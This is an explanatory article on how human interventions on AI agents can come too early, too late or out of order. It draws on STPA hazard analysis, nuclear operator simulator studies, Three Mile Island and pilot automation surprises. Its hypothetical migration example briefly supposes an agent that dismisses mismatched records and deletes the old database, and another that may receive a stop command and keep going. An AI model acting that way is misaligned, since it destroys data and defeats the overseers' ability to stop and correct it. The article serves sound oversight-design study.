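# When human interventions on autonomous AI agents arrive too early, too late or out of order

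## What makes an intervention too early, too late or out of order?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as running code, changing files or sending messages. The people in charge of an agent can usually intervene while it works, by approving an action before it happens, correcting the agent, stopping it or undoing what it has done. A well-chosen intervention can still fail because of when it arrives. For example, stopping an agent a minute after it has deleted a database doesn't prevent the deletion, and stopping it halfway through a transfer may do more damage than letting the transfer finish. Safety engineers encountered both problems in aircraft and spacecraft long before AI agents existed, and their terms fit agents fairly well.

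Most agents today consist of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs an action, such as a database command. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This cycle of observing, deciding and acting repeats until the model signals that it has finished or something else ends the run.

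Suppose a company gives an agent the job of moving its customer records to a new database. The agent works through five steps:

1. It copies the records from the old database to the new one.
2. It checks the copy against the original.
3. It switches traffic, so that the company's website reads from and writes to the new database.
4. It deletes the old database.
5. It emails the customers to tell them that the move is complete.

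The shop stays open throughout, and new orders go into the old database until step 3 and into the new one afterwards. An engineer watches the run.

### What the engineer can do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening. Its examples of intervention include correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and slower measures such as retraining the system. Minutes and seconds matter most in what the paper calls real-time oversight, where someone halts, modifies or overrides an output before harm occurs.

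In the migration, the engineer has six such moves. She can approve or refuse an action that the agent proposes, such as the deletion in step 4. She can correct the agent, for instance by telling it to compare order totals as well as the number of records. She can pause the agent, which allows the run to resume later, or stop it, which ends the run. She can revoke its access by removing a password or permission. The agent may then keep requesting the deletion, but the database will reject the request. She can also roll back the agent, its environment or both to an earlier state, for example by pointing the website at the old database again.

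### The control loop

The vocabulary for mistimed interventions comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that finds hazards by asking how each command in a system could become unsafe. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the method in the *STPA Handbook*. Accidents happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. The handbook therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which something has to keep a process within safe limits.

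In a heating system, for example, the thermostat is the controller and the air in the room is the controlled process. Switching on the heating is a control action, a command from the controller to the process. The temperature reading is feedback. The controller uses feedback to update its process model, which is its estimate of the process's present state, and uses that model to choose the next command. A thermostat's process model is little more than a stored temperature, while a person's is a mental picture that draws on training and expectation as well as the latest reading.

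In the migration, the engineer is the controller and the agent is the controlled process. The agent is also a controller, since it commands the two databases. Leveson and Thomas describe the same arrangement in an airliner, where the crew controls the automation and the automation controls the aircraft. Because the agent sits between the engineer and the databases, most of what she knows about them comes from the agent's reports, unless she has a separate view of them.

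Leveson and Thomas stress that drawing a line from controller to process does not mean the process will obey. A stop command can get lost, or the agent can receive it and keep going. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, lists what a controller needs to succeed: a clear goal, the means to act, a view of how the system is behaving, and an adequate model of the system. The view has to be timely as well as accurate. A sensor that updates once a minute is fast enough for some systems but too slow to be useful for others.

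### The steps of STPA

An STPA analysis has four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In the migration, one loss would be the permanent disappearance of customer records, and the matching hazard is that no complete copy of the records exists. Second, the analysts draw the control loops. Third, they ask when giving or withholding each control action would lead to a hazard, and they call those cases unsafe control actions. Fourth, they look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would do the unsafe thing or why a safe command would not take effect.

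In the third step, Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. They illustrate them with an automatic brake on an airliner:

1. The controller does not provide the action when it is needed. The brake does not come on after landing.
2. The controller provides the action where doing so causes a hazard. The brake comes on during a normal take-off.
3. The controller provides a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brake comes on too many seconds after touchdown.
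4. The controller stops the action too soon or applies it too long. The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. An action of the wrong strength or direction falls under the second heading, so an engineer who grants the agent wider permissions than the job needs has made an error of content, regardless of when they do it.

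A full entry names the controller, the kind of fault, the control action, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, the engineer stops the agent too late, after it has begun to delete the old database, and no complete copy of the records remains. The context must describe the actual situation. The engineer's belief at that moment belongs in the loss scenario, as a possible cause. If her screen still showed step 2, her stop would still be late, and the screen would help explain why.

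*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied the method to several AI systems and found that it needed little adjustment. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied it to the most advanced AI systems and to the people who run them.

### Early or unnecessary, late or missing

An unnecessary stop is easy to confuse with an early one. If the engineer stops a healthy migration because the progress bar seems stuck, the stop is unnecessary, and waiting longer to make it would not have been better. Suppose instead that the copy is faulty and she stops the agent halfway through the traffic switch, when half of the web servers write to the old database and half to the new. That stop is justified but too early, because the agent has not reached a safe stopping point, a state in which it can halt without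 leaving linked work half done.

Unnecessary stops and early stops have different remedies. Better evidence of trouble prevents unnecessary stops. Preventing early ones requires a way to see, or to enforce, the next safe stopping point. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because the stop ends the run that would have shown which error it was.

Late and missing stops also have different causes. If nobody stops the agent, there may have been no alarm, or nobody may have had the authority to act. When a stop comes after the records are gone, the alarm, the decision and the command all worked but together took too long.

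Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024) put these distinctions into logic in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, a paper on turning STPA results into rules that software can check. They divide time into steps. Write *c* for "the situation that calls for the action holds" and *a* for "the controller issues the action". Their rule against lateness is, in essence:

always: if not *c* now, then at the next step (if *c*, then *a*)

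In other words, the action has to come at the first step at which the situation calls for it. Their rule against earliness is:

always: if not *c* now and *c* at the next step, then not *a* now

The second rule applies only if the right moment does arrive. If *c* never becomes true, the action was uncalled for rather than early, and a different rule covers it. The half-finished switch and the stuck progress bar differ in the same way. However, the second rule checks only the step directly before the right moment, so it misses a one-off command issued two steps before, such as an approval to delete a database.

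Whether an intervention is late or missing depends on how "not provided" is read. Under one reading, the action must occur at every step while the situation lasts, which Petzold and von Hanxleden point out already rules out any delay. They prefer to require the action at least once before the situation ends. Under their rules, a stop that comes after the situation has ended still counts as both missing and late. In everyday speech it is just late, and that sense is more useful here because it distinguishes an engineer who never acted from one who acted too slowly.

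### How the wording changes the class

Sometimes the class depends on how the analyst describes the command. Leveson and Thomas show this with the aircraft brake. If "brake" is one continuous action, then the action stopped too soon when the brake releases before the aircraft has slowed enough. If the design has separate commands for "start braking" and "stop braking", the same event is a "stop braking" command that came too early. The same is true of pausing an agent. Suppose the engineer pauses the migration between the check and the switch and leaves it for six hours, while new orders pile up in the old database. The analyst can say either that she applied the pause too long or that she gave the command to resume too late.

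Another of their tables covers an uncrewed cargo craft arriving at the International Space Station, whose crew can order it to abort. The crew may fail to send the command in an emergency, or send it too late to avoid a collision. Sending it while the station is holding the craft is also a hazard, and the table lists this in two places. It appears under commands that cause a hazard when provided, and again in the timing column as an abort sent too early, before the station has released the craft.

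The loss of the Mars Polar Lander can be read in the same two ways. As the spacecraft came down, its legs unfolded and shook, and the sensors in its feet sent a brief signal that looked like touchdown, so the computer shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) lists this as a shut-off command provided while the lander was in the air. One could equally call it a correct command that came too early, since every landing ends with it.

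None of this does much harm to a single analysis, because the hazard is recorded under one heading or the other, but it limits what analysts can learn from counts. If one team records 20 late interventions and another records 20 missing ones, part of the difference may be in how they worded them. *From Silos to Systems* adds that in AI systems, which kind applied often depended more on the social and technical setting than on timing or sequence in a purely technical sense.

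### Timing against the process, not the clock

Both timing rules define an action as early or late relative to a change in the state of the process, not by a number of seconds. Elapsed time matters only after that change. Petzold and von Hanxleden allow no delay after the change, which suits software but is impossible for people. The brake example is less strict and allows a fixed number of seconds after touchdown.

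A human intervention is too late when the intervention delay is longer than the time window. Both start at the first sign of trouble. The delay ends when the intervention takes effect, and the window ends when harm can no longer be prevented.

Suppose the check's log shows the first mismatched records at 14:00. The agent treats them as harmless, switches traffic and begins to delete the old database at 14:04, so the window is four minutes. The alert takes one minute to reach the engineer, she needs three to understand it, and the agent takes another minute to finish its current command before it stops. The total delay is five minutes, so the stop comes a minute late. If the switch had taken an hour, the same delay would have left plenty of time.

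An intervention can be well timed even if it comes before any sign of trouble. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a driver who predicts that a hill will slow the car and presses the accelerator at the foot of it, before the car has begun to slow. An engineer who pauses an agent just before a deletion, because deletions are dangerous, is also acting on a prediction.

Predictions and reactions both depend on the process model, which is only as current as the feedback that updates it. If the engineer's dashboard refreshes every five minutes, it may show the agent checking records when the agent has already switched the traffic. She will then choose an intervention that would have made sense earlier. Feedback can also arrive out of order or not at all. Controllers also tend to assume that a command has worked because they gave it. After clicking "pause", the engineer may update her process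 model to "paused" and look away.

Delay can also occur after a command is given. Leveson and Thomas describe a military aircraft on which a maintenance worker was working at the bomb-bay door while a mechanical lock held it open. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but it didn't move until the worker released the lock several hours later. The command was still active, so the door closed and killed him. An approval can also take effect late. If the engineer approves the deletion at noon and the agent runs it at six, after the situation has changed, her approval is stale.

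### The migration, mistimed

Three moments in the migration change what an intervention can achieve. Once the agent has switched the traffic, new orders exist only in the new database, so rolling back means copying them to the old one. Once it has deleted the old database, rolling back is impossible unless someone kept a backup. Once the emails have gone out, nobody can unsend them, although a second email can correct them. The table shows how "approve", "stop" and "roll back" each go wrong around these points.

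| Intervention | Too early | Too late | Out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The engineer approves the deletion while the agent is still checking the copy. The agent may delete the only complete set of records. | She approves the switch six hours after the check. The old database has taken new orders since, and the copy lacks them. | She approves the deletion before the switch. The website loses the database that it is still using. |
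| Stop | She stops the agent halfway through the switch. Some web servers write to the old database and some to the new. | Her stop takes effect after the agent has deleted the old database. | She stops the agent and then tells it to send traffic back to the old database. The stopped agent cannot do so. |
| Roll back | She sends traffic back to the old database before anyone has copied the newest orders into it. Customers find orders missing. | She tries to send traffic back after the deletion. | She sends traffic back before she stops the agent. The agent finds the switch undone and repeats it. |

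Each entry in the last column involves two steps that would have been safe in the reverse order. Some of them could also be classed as early. For example, the deletion approved before the switch was also approved too soon. Classing it as an error of order is useful in practice because it shows that nothing linked the two approvals. A system that blocks the deletion until the switch is complete prevents the error, no matter when the engineer approves it.

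## How long do nuclear operators need, and what happens when they act too soon?

An intervention comes too late when people need more time than the process leaves them. Nuclear engineers have tried to estimate both the time needed and the time available since the 1970s, because reactor designers must decide which safety systems start automatically and which can wait for a person.

At first designers went by convention. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, describe a "ten-minute rule", under which a design could not depend on an operator during the first ten minutes of an accident. Nobody had written the rule down or given a basis for it, and designers often used other figures. In 1973 the American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body, began work on a formal standard, whose draft became known as ANSI-N660. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, voted against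 the first version and suggested margins as long as an hour. A 1976 trial version required 10 minutes for the milder and more common events and 20 for the rest. The drafters recognised they had no data to justify these figures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory set out to collect some for the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### Response times in the simulator

Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, put 24 teams of operators from three utilities through ten malfunctions in a full simulator of a boiling-water reactor's control room. Each team had three or four people, and a computer recorded every switch they moved. The response time ran from the first alarm, or from the fault itself for two malfunctions, to the first correct action by anyone on the team. Krois and Haas (1985) explain in *Collection and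 Analysis of Training Simulator Data* that the operators did not know which events were coming and were told to respond as they would in a real plant.

By then the draft standard allowed 5, 10 or 20 minutes before the first action, depending on how rare and severe the event was. The drafters wanted 95% of crews to respond within that time.

| Malfunction | Average response (geometric mean) | 95% of crews respond within | Draft standard allows |
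|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater flow controller fails | 12 s | 69 s | 5 min |
| Shutdown cooling lost | 7 s | 57 s | 5 min |
| Feedwater pump stops | 10 s | 55 s | 5 min |
| Turbine stops | 17 s | 54 s | 5 min |
| Condenser tube leaks | 75 s | 322 s | 5 min |
| High radioactivity in cooling water | 112 s | 297 s | 5 min |
| Condenser vacuum lost | 185 s | 387 s | 5 min |
| Off-site power lost | 12 s | 55 s | 10 min |
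| Main steam relief valve fails | 89 s | 350 s | 10 min |
| Fuel element damaged | 7 s | 22 s | 20 min |

Crews met the draft's limit in eight of the ten events, but missed it by 22 seconds in the condenser leak and by 87 seconds in the loss of vacuum.

An event's severity did not predict how long operators took to respond. Fuel damage was the most serious of the ten events and had one of the fastest responses, because its alarms were specific and the first step was simple. For the condenser leak, operators had to check several instruments to find which of four condensers was leaking. For the relief valve, someone had to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel. Beare and colleagues concluded that the clarity of the signs explained the response times better than the draft's categories did. They could not test whether real danger slows people down, because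 the events were simulated.

A fast response could still be too late. When the feedwater controller failed, one team took manual control after four seconds, before the alarm sounded, and kept the reactor running. Eight other teams did not control the water level in time, and the reactor shut down automatically. One of those eight has a recorded response time of 23 seconds, but by then it was responding to the shutdown.

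Crews also omitted 33 of the 614 switch movements that the written procedures required, or 5.4%. Some of these were minor housekeeping, and the researchers counted a skipped step that involved four switches as four errors. Bott, Haas and colleagues (1981), in *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, had earlier put ten teams through seven events on a simulator of a pressurized-water reactor, which keeps its water liquid under high pressure and uses it to boil water in a separate circuit. Beare and colleagues give the omission rate in that study as 7.6%, and note that its subjects were trainees, while their own held licences.

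Faster teams did not seem to be less accurate. Five of the six fastest boiling-water reactor teams omitted nothing, although the overall link between speed and accuracy was too weak to be statistically significant. Across events, however, omissions were more common where the first response was quick. Beare and colleagues suspected that crews handled the quick events from memory and the slow ones using the written procedure, but they had not recorded when anyone opened the procedures.

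### When a design may rely on a person

The draft became a standard, ANS-58.8, in 1984. According to ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), the standard determines whether an operator may start or adjust a safety system, or whether the designer must automate the action or change the system. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the intervals from the 1994 edition. In the table, *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch.

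| Kind of event | Expected frequency per reactor | Time to diagnose | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + *n* min |
| Infrequent | Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + *n* min |
| Limiting fault | Rarer than once in 100 years | 20 min | 5 + *n* min |

An action with a single manipulation therefore takes 7, 14 or 26 minutes. Suppose a limiting fault will breach a safety limit 30 minutes after the first alarm, and the pump that prevents this takes 3 minutes to have an effect. The operator then has 27 minutes to start the pump. If that takes one manipulation, the standard requires 26 minutes, so the design may rely on a person. If it takes three, the standard requires 28 minutes, so the pump has to start automatically.

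Enough time is only one of the conditions. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) quotes another from the 1984 edition, which lets the designer give a job to an operator only if one wrong manipulation would not breach the design limits. The notice also describes a new procedure at the Salem 2 plant in New Jersey, which assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling from one water source to another after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could do it in that time. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the valve failure that made the task hardest, and the owner's analysis left out mistakes that would slow the crew down.

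The NRC staff wanted to use the 1994 edition of the ANS standard to settle the question of operator action in general. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards advised against it in 1995 because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. NRC's *Item B-17* records that the staff closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, pointing instead to better training, new emergency procedures and risk studies of individual plants. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating and tracking the time limits on manual actions.

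### The 30-minute rule

Several regulators outside the United States use a single, longer interval. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects that safety should not depend on any human action for about 30 minutes, according to its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). The association of western European regulators uses the same figure for existing reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, as examples of cautious assumptions.

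The rules don't all measure operators' time from the same point. The European rule measures it from the event that starts the accident, while Britain's ONR measures it from the moment operators receive an indication that a safety system has to act. If that indication takes ten minutes to appear, the British rule gives operators ten more minutes.

South Korean safety analyses also assume 30 minutes for many accidents. Lee and colleagues consider that too cautious. They point out that, for the same broken pipe, the NRC accepted operator action after 10 minutes in the American plant design on which the Korean reactors are based.

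The 30-minute figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and have many alarms to interpret. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule limits what a design may depend on, so operators can still act sooner, for example by starting a safety system before it starts automatically.

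### From fixed limits to probabilities

Under a fixed 30-minute limit, 29 minutes is too short and 30 is enough. A time-reliability curve avoids this sharp cutoff by giving the probability that a crew has not yet diagnosed an event *t* minutes after the first sign. The 1983 handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), one of the best-known collections of human error estimates, includes such curves.

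The simulator data show how one works. Beare and colleagues found that their response times roughly followed a log-normal distribution, in which most values are short and a few are very long. The probability that a crew has not acted by time *t* is then:

P(no action by *t*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / *s*)

Here *m* is the median response time, *s* measures how widely crews differ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the loss of condenser vacuum, *m* was 185 seconds and 95% of crews responded within about 386, which makes *s* about 0.45. The formula then gives:

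- after 5 minutes, a 14% chance that the crew has not acted;
- after 10 minutes, 0.4%;
- after 30 minutes, about 1 in 5 million.

The first two results are reasonable, but the third is not credible. It extends a curve based on about 20 crews far beyond their slowest response of 385 seconds. It also assumes that every crew will reach the right answer given enough time, but a crew that has misread the event may never do so. When the NRC estimated the value of more automation, it assumed far higher failure rates. For trained operators, it used 1 in 100 in the stressful early period and 1 in 1,000 later, compared with 1 in 10,000 for automatic controls. The agency had not measured these rates either.

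Later work looked beyond the time of the first action. *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the final report of the Oak Ridge programme by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, proposed a computer model with separate stages for detecting a disturbance, working out what it means, operating the equipment and recovering from errors. The model predicts a probability distribution for the time a crew will take to complete the whole task correctly. Krois and Haas describe later simulator experiments that also tracked the state of the plant, for example how many seconds the cooling water spent too close to its boiling point. Response time alone does not show whether a crew kept the plant under control, as the feedwater controller failure had demonstrated.

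The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, ran its Operator Reliability Experiments at the end of the 1980s. The next new method in the timeline in Kelly and Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009) dates from 1992 and uses decision trees of possible causes. Time-reliability curves do not explain why a crew fails, so the NRC warned in its 2006 *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* that a method based on time alone is unsuitable where analysts need to know the causes of failure. The NRC's newer methods treat the time as uncertain and also model how people misunderstand a situation.

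### Two timing errors at Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant involved a misunderstanding that lasted more than two hours. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island 2, a pressurized-water reactor in Pennsylvania. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure in its cooling system rose. As designed, a relief valve opened to release the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds.

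The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape through it. A light on the control panel showed that the system had commanded the valve to close by cutting the electric power that held it open. Nothing directly showed the valve's position, and the operators assumed that it had shut.

After two minutes, emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators switched one off at about four and a half minutes and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They were watching the water level rise in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. But the system was losing water. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor turned to steam and pushed the remaining water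 up into the pressurizer. A rising level together with falling pressure should have suggested a leak, but the crew had never seen this combination in the plant or in a simulator.

The second error was to leave the relief valve open. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve in the same pipe. One of their procedures required this if the drain pipe behind the relief valve reached 130°F, and it reached 285°F. But the relief valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so they were used to high readings there. More than 100 alarms also went off within the first few minutes. The operators closed the backup valve at 6:22 a.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. Accounts differ on whose idea it was, but one operator testified that they had run out of other things to try.

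By then it was too late to save the core. In the preliminary chronology in NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the core began to heat up between 1 hour 45 minutes and 2 hours into the accident, so the crew closed the valve 20 to 40 minutes after the heating began. If the crew had left the emergency pumps at full flow, the open valve would have caused little harm, and they would have had much longer to find it. Even after closing the valve, they took almost another hour to turn the pumps back up.

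A 30-minute rule would not have helped the operators find the leak, since they had more than four times that long. The draft standard also did not deal with errors like the first one. Bott and Haas note that it set times for completing the right action but did not cover the consequences of a wrong one.

Eight days after the accident, the NRC told the owners of similar reactors when crews may turn the emergency pumps off. Once the pumps have started because of low pressure, they must keep running until one of two conditions holds:

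- a second set of pumps is supplying more than 1,000 gallons a minute each, and the situation has been stable for 20 minutes;
- the emergency pumps have run for 20 minutes, and the water is at least 50°F below its boiling point throughout the system.

If the water later comes closer to boiling than that, the operators must turn the pumps back on. The NRC also told them not to rely on the pressurizer level alone. Under ONR's current guidance, which goes further, operators should be unable to switch off or weaken a working safety system during the first 30 minutes while a signal still calls for it.

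### Too early or stopped too soon?

The NRC wrote that the level reading led the operators to "prematurely terminate" the flow of emergency cooling water. In STPA, their decision to cut the flow fits two of the four kinds of unsafe control action. The operators stopped an action too soon if the control action is the injection of water, which continues over a period, or gave a command too early if it is their command to reduce the flow. The aircraft brake example involves the same choice of wording.

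STPA requires the analyst to name the controller, which favours calling the operators' action "too early", because an automatic system had started the injection and the operators' own command was to reduce it. For preventing a repeat, "stopped too soon" is probably more useful, because it raises the question of how long the injection has to last. The NRC's new conditions based that mostly on the state of the plant, with a minimum of 20 minutes.

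Cutting the flow during a leak is wrong at any time, but operators have to end the injection at some point, and these operators believed they had reached that point.

### What carries over to AI agents

The response times probably don't carry over to agent oversight, except as a lower limit. The simulator crews were trained, had written procedures, were sitting at the controls, and faced kinds of events that engineers had studied in advance. An engineer who oversees an agent may be busy with something else when the alert arrives, and may never have seen the agent fail in this way. In the migration example, the engineer needed three minutes to understand the alert, about as long as an average crew needed to respond to the loss of condenser vacuum.

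The supervisor also works alone, whereas Beare and colleagues recorded the first correct action by anyone on the team. They point out how much a team helps. If each person has an even chance of being faster than average, a team of four has a 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 94% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 50% for a single supervisor.

The findings about signs and safeguards should carry over better to agents. Response times depended more on how clear the alarms were than on how severe the event was, and an agent's supervisor will also respond faster if the alert lists the records that failed the check and the steps to take. In the migration, the record count is a close counterpart to the pressurizer level. If the count looks complete, the engineer may cancel a slow comparison of the records' contents even though the copy is faulty. Under a rule like the NRC's, the comparison would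 run until it had covered every table, regardless of the record count.

ONR allows exceptions to its 30-minute rule, and these suggest when a person can realistically stop something quickly. Its example is a crane driver responding to an alarm, who is already controlling the load, faces only a few obvious faults, and always has the same correct response, which is to stop. An engineer watching an agent search through documents is in much the same position. She is not in that position during the migration's traffic switch, because stopping partway through is not safe.

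The company can often give engineers more time to act without much difficulty, whereas reactor operators have to deal with fuel that goes on producing heat after shutdown. If the agent has to wait a day between switching the traffic and deleting the old database, an engineer who needs three minutes, or three hours, to understand an alert can still save the records.

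## Why do pilots misjudge when to step in on automation?

An engineer with enough time to act can still step in too late if she doesn't notice the trouble. Airline pilots face the same problem. On a modern airliner, automation does much of the flying while two pilots supervise it. They can react within seconds, but they often notice that something is wrong only when the aircraft does something odd.

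Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define an automation surprise as a situation in which the automatic flight system surprises the crew by what it does or fails to do. They draw on "Automation Surprises", a 1997 handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings. Pilots in these situations typically ask "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

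### How a surprise develops

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and what it aims for. In one mode, for example, an autopilot levels off at a chosen altitude, and in another it keeps climbing. Mode confusion means that the pilots believe one mode is active when the automation is in another. It leads to a surprise in five steps:

1. The automation changes mode. A pilot may have selected the wrong one, or the automation may have switched by itself because of an earlier input, its internal logic or a sensor reading.
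2. The display shows the change only weakly, for example as a new abbreviation among several others.
3. The pilots don't register the change, so their process model still contains the old mode.
4. The aircraft does something they did not expect. It may fly past the point where it should have begun its descent, or climb through the altitude where it should have levelled off.
5. The pilots realise that their process model was wrong and begin to recover.

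Woods and Sarter found that crews generally miss the mismatch on the displays and notice it at the fourth step, from the aircraft's movement. That can leave too little time to recover.

Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute and should level off at 10,000 feet. At 8,000 feet the autopilot switches to a mode that keeps climbing. A pilot who reads the new mode's label right away has a minute to correct it, but one who notices only when the altimeter passes 10,000 feet has already missed the altitude. Thirty seconds later the aircraft is 1,000 feet too high, which is the usual vertical spacing between airliners. Even if both pilots react equally fast once they notice, the second is late because he noticed a minute after the mode changed.

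According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise pilots when it acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilots don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An AI agent meets the first condition by design, since people use agents to avoid giving a command for every step.

Pressure makes the problem worse because the more trouble an aircraft is in, the more its crew has to monitor, discuss and work out, and a clumsy interface adds to their work at the same time. Pilots also have to judge when to switch the automation off. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that this was the most important thing for pilots to learn.

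### Three surprises a year

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about their experience on ordinary flights. The pilots reported about three surprises a year each, or roughly one in every 100 flights for the typical respondent, who flew 28 flights a month. Under 10% of the surprises reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

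One pilot described entering a new approach into the flight computer when the aircraft was already on approach. In the navigation mode that was active, the aircraft can turn back towards the start of the new route. The pilot understood why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. Most of the events were probably harmless like this one, since only one caused damage.

The survey relies on self-report, so it leaves out mode changes that pilots never noticed or don't remember. Pilots also can't reliably say how long a change had gone unnoticed before they discovered it, so the survey is weak evidence of how late they usually are. Participation was voluntary, and pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to respond, which would make the estimate of three a year too high.

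### Lapses in monitoring or failures of sense-making?

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. The first is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, in which automation that keeps working well makes people trust it too much, so they watch it less and lose track of what it is doing. In this model, the cause is an individual's lapse, which an observer could in principle judge against an ideal way of dividing attention.

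Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) offer the other explanation, based on sense-making, the continuous effort to fit what one observes to what one expects. Pilots interpret each new sign based on their current picture of the flight, and may explain away signs that don't fit. They are surprised when the mismatch becomes too large to explain away. On this account, understanding depends on the pilots and the machine together, and a surprise is a breakdown in their coordination.

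De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions from the models and compared them with what 180 pilots reported about their latest surprise.

| Question | Lapses in monitoring | Sense-making | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trust fall afterwards? | Yes, perhaps sharply after a single event | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change and 9% a marked fall |
| Who discovers the problem? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot in 89% of cases, an alert in 7%, the other pilot in 5% |
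| What causes it? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | System malfunction in 63% of events, with several other causes behind it |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the data fit sense-making better on all three points. The answers about trust are the most convincing, though pilots may not know or admit how far their trust has fallen. The answers about discovery are weaker evidence because the survey could not include surprises that nobody caught, and because pilots may prefer to remember catching the problem themselves, as De Boer and Dekker acknowledge. The significance tests show only that pilots did not spread their answers evenly over the options, so they don't establish which explanation fits better.

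The evidence on causes is the weakest. De Boer and Dekker count "system malfunction" as a sign of poor understanding, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. That is plausible, but it is their interpretation, not the pilots' answer. Their 12% figure for too much trust is its share of all 315 reasons that pilots ticked. Pilots ticked it for 38 of the 180 events, or 21%. If the 19% figure for lack of knowledge is a share of events, pilots named too much trust slightly more often. But when asked about surprises in general, pilots rated lack of knowledge as the more frequent cause (3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale).

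The two explanations call for different ways to make interventions earlier. If lapses cause most surprises, reminders to check the displays, alerts or a colleague who also watches should help. If failed sense-making causes most of them, more watching helps less, because a pilot can look straight at a mode label and misunderstand it. Clearer feedback about what the automation will do next and practice with ambiguous and conflicting signs would help more.

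In the database migration, the first approach would be to tell the engineer to check her dashboard every minute. The second would be to replace the dashboard's "Step 3 of 5" with a warning that 212 records don't match and that the agent will delete the originals in four minutes. The second looks more promising, and it would also help an engineer whose attention had lapsed.

### What surprise does to the response

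After noticing a problem, pilots still have to respond correctly. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested how surprise affects that response. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours each, flew a moving simulator into an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

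Each pilot first practised the recovery and then met the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half had the surprise stall first. For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots it would come as they passed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they said the next part of the experiment was about illusions of movement. Just before the surprise stall, they also asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, which drew their eyes away from the flight displays.

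The researchers checked four parts of the recovery procedure. In the table, Cohen's *d* measures the size of the difference, and 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Measure | Expected stall | Surprise stall | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Lowered the nose first, without strong roll or rudder inputs at the same time | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
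| Lowered the nose promptly and long enough to avoid late or repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Used the trim, which adjusts the tail, to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 s | 4.1 s | 2.09 |

Fourteen pilots followed fewer parts of the procedure when surprised, and none followed more. Several of their errors were in timing or order. One pilot lowered the nose and corrected the roll at the same time, although the nose should be lowered first. Another raised the nose again too early and set off a second stall warning.

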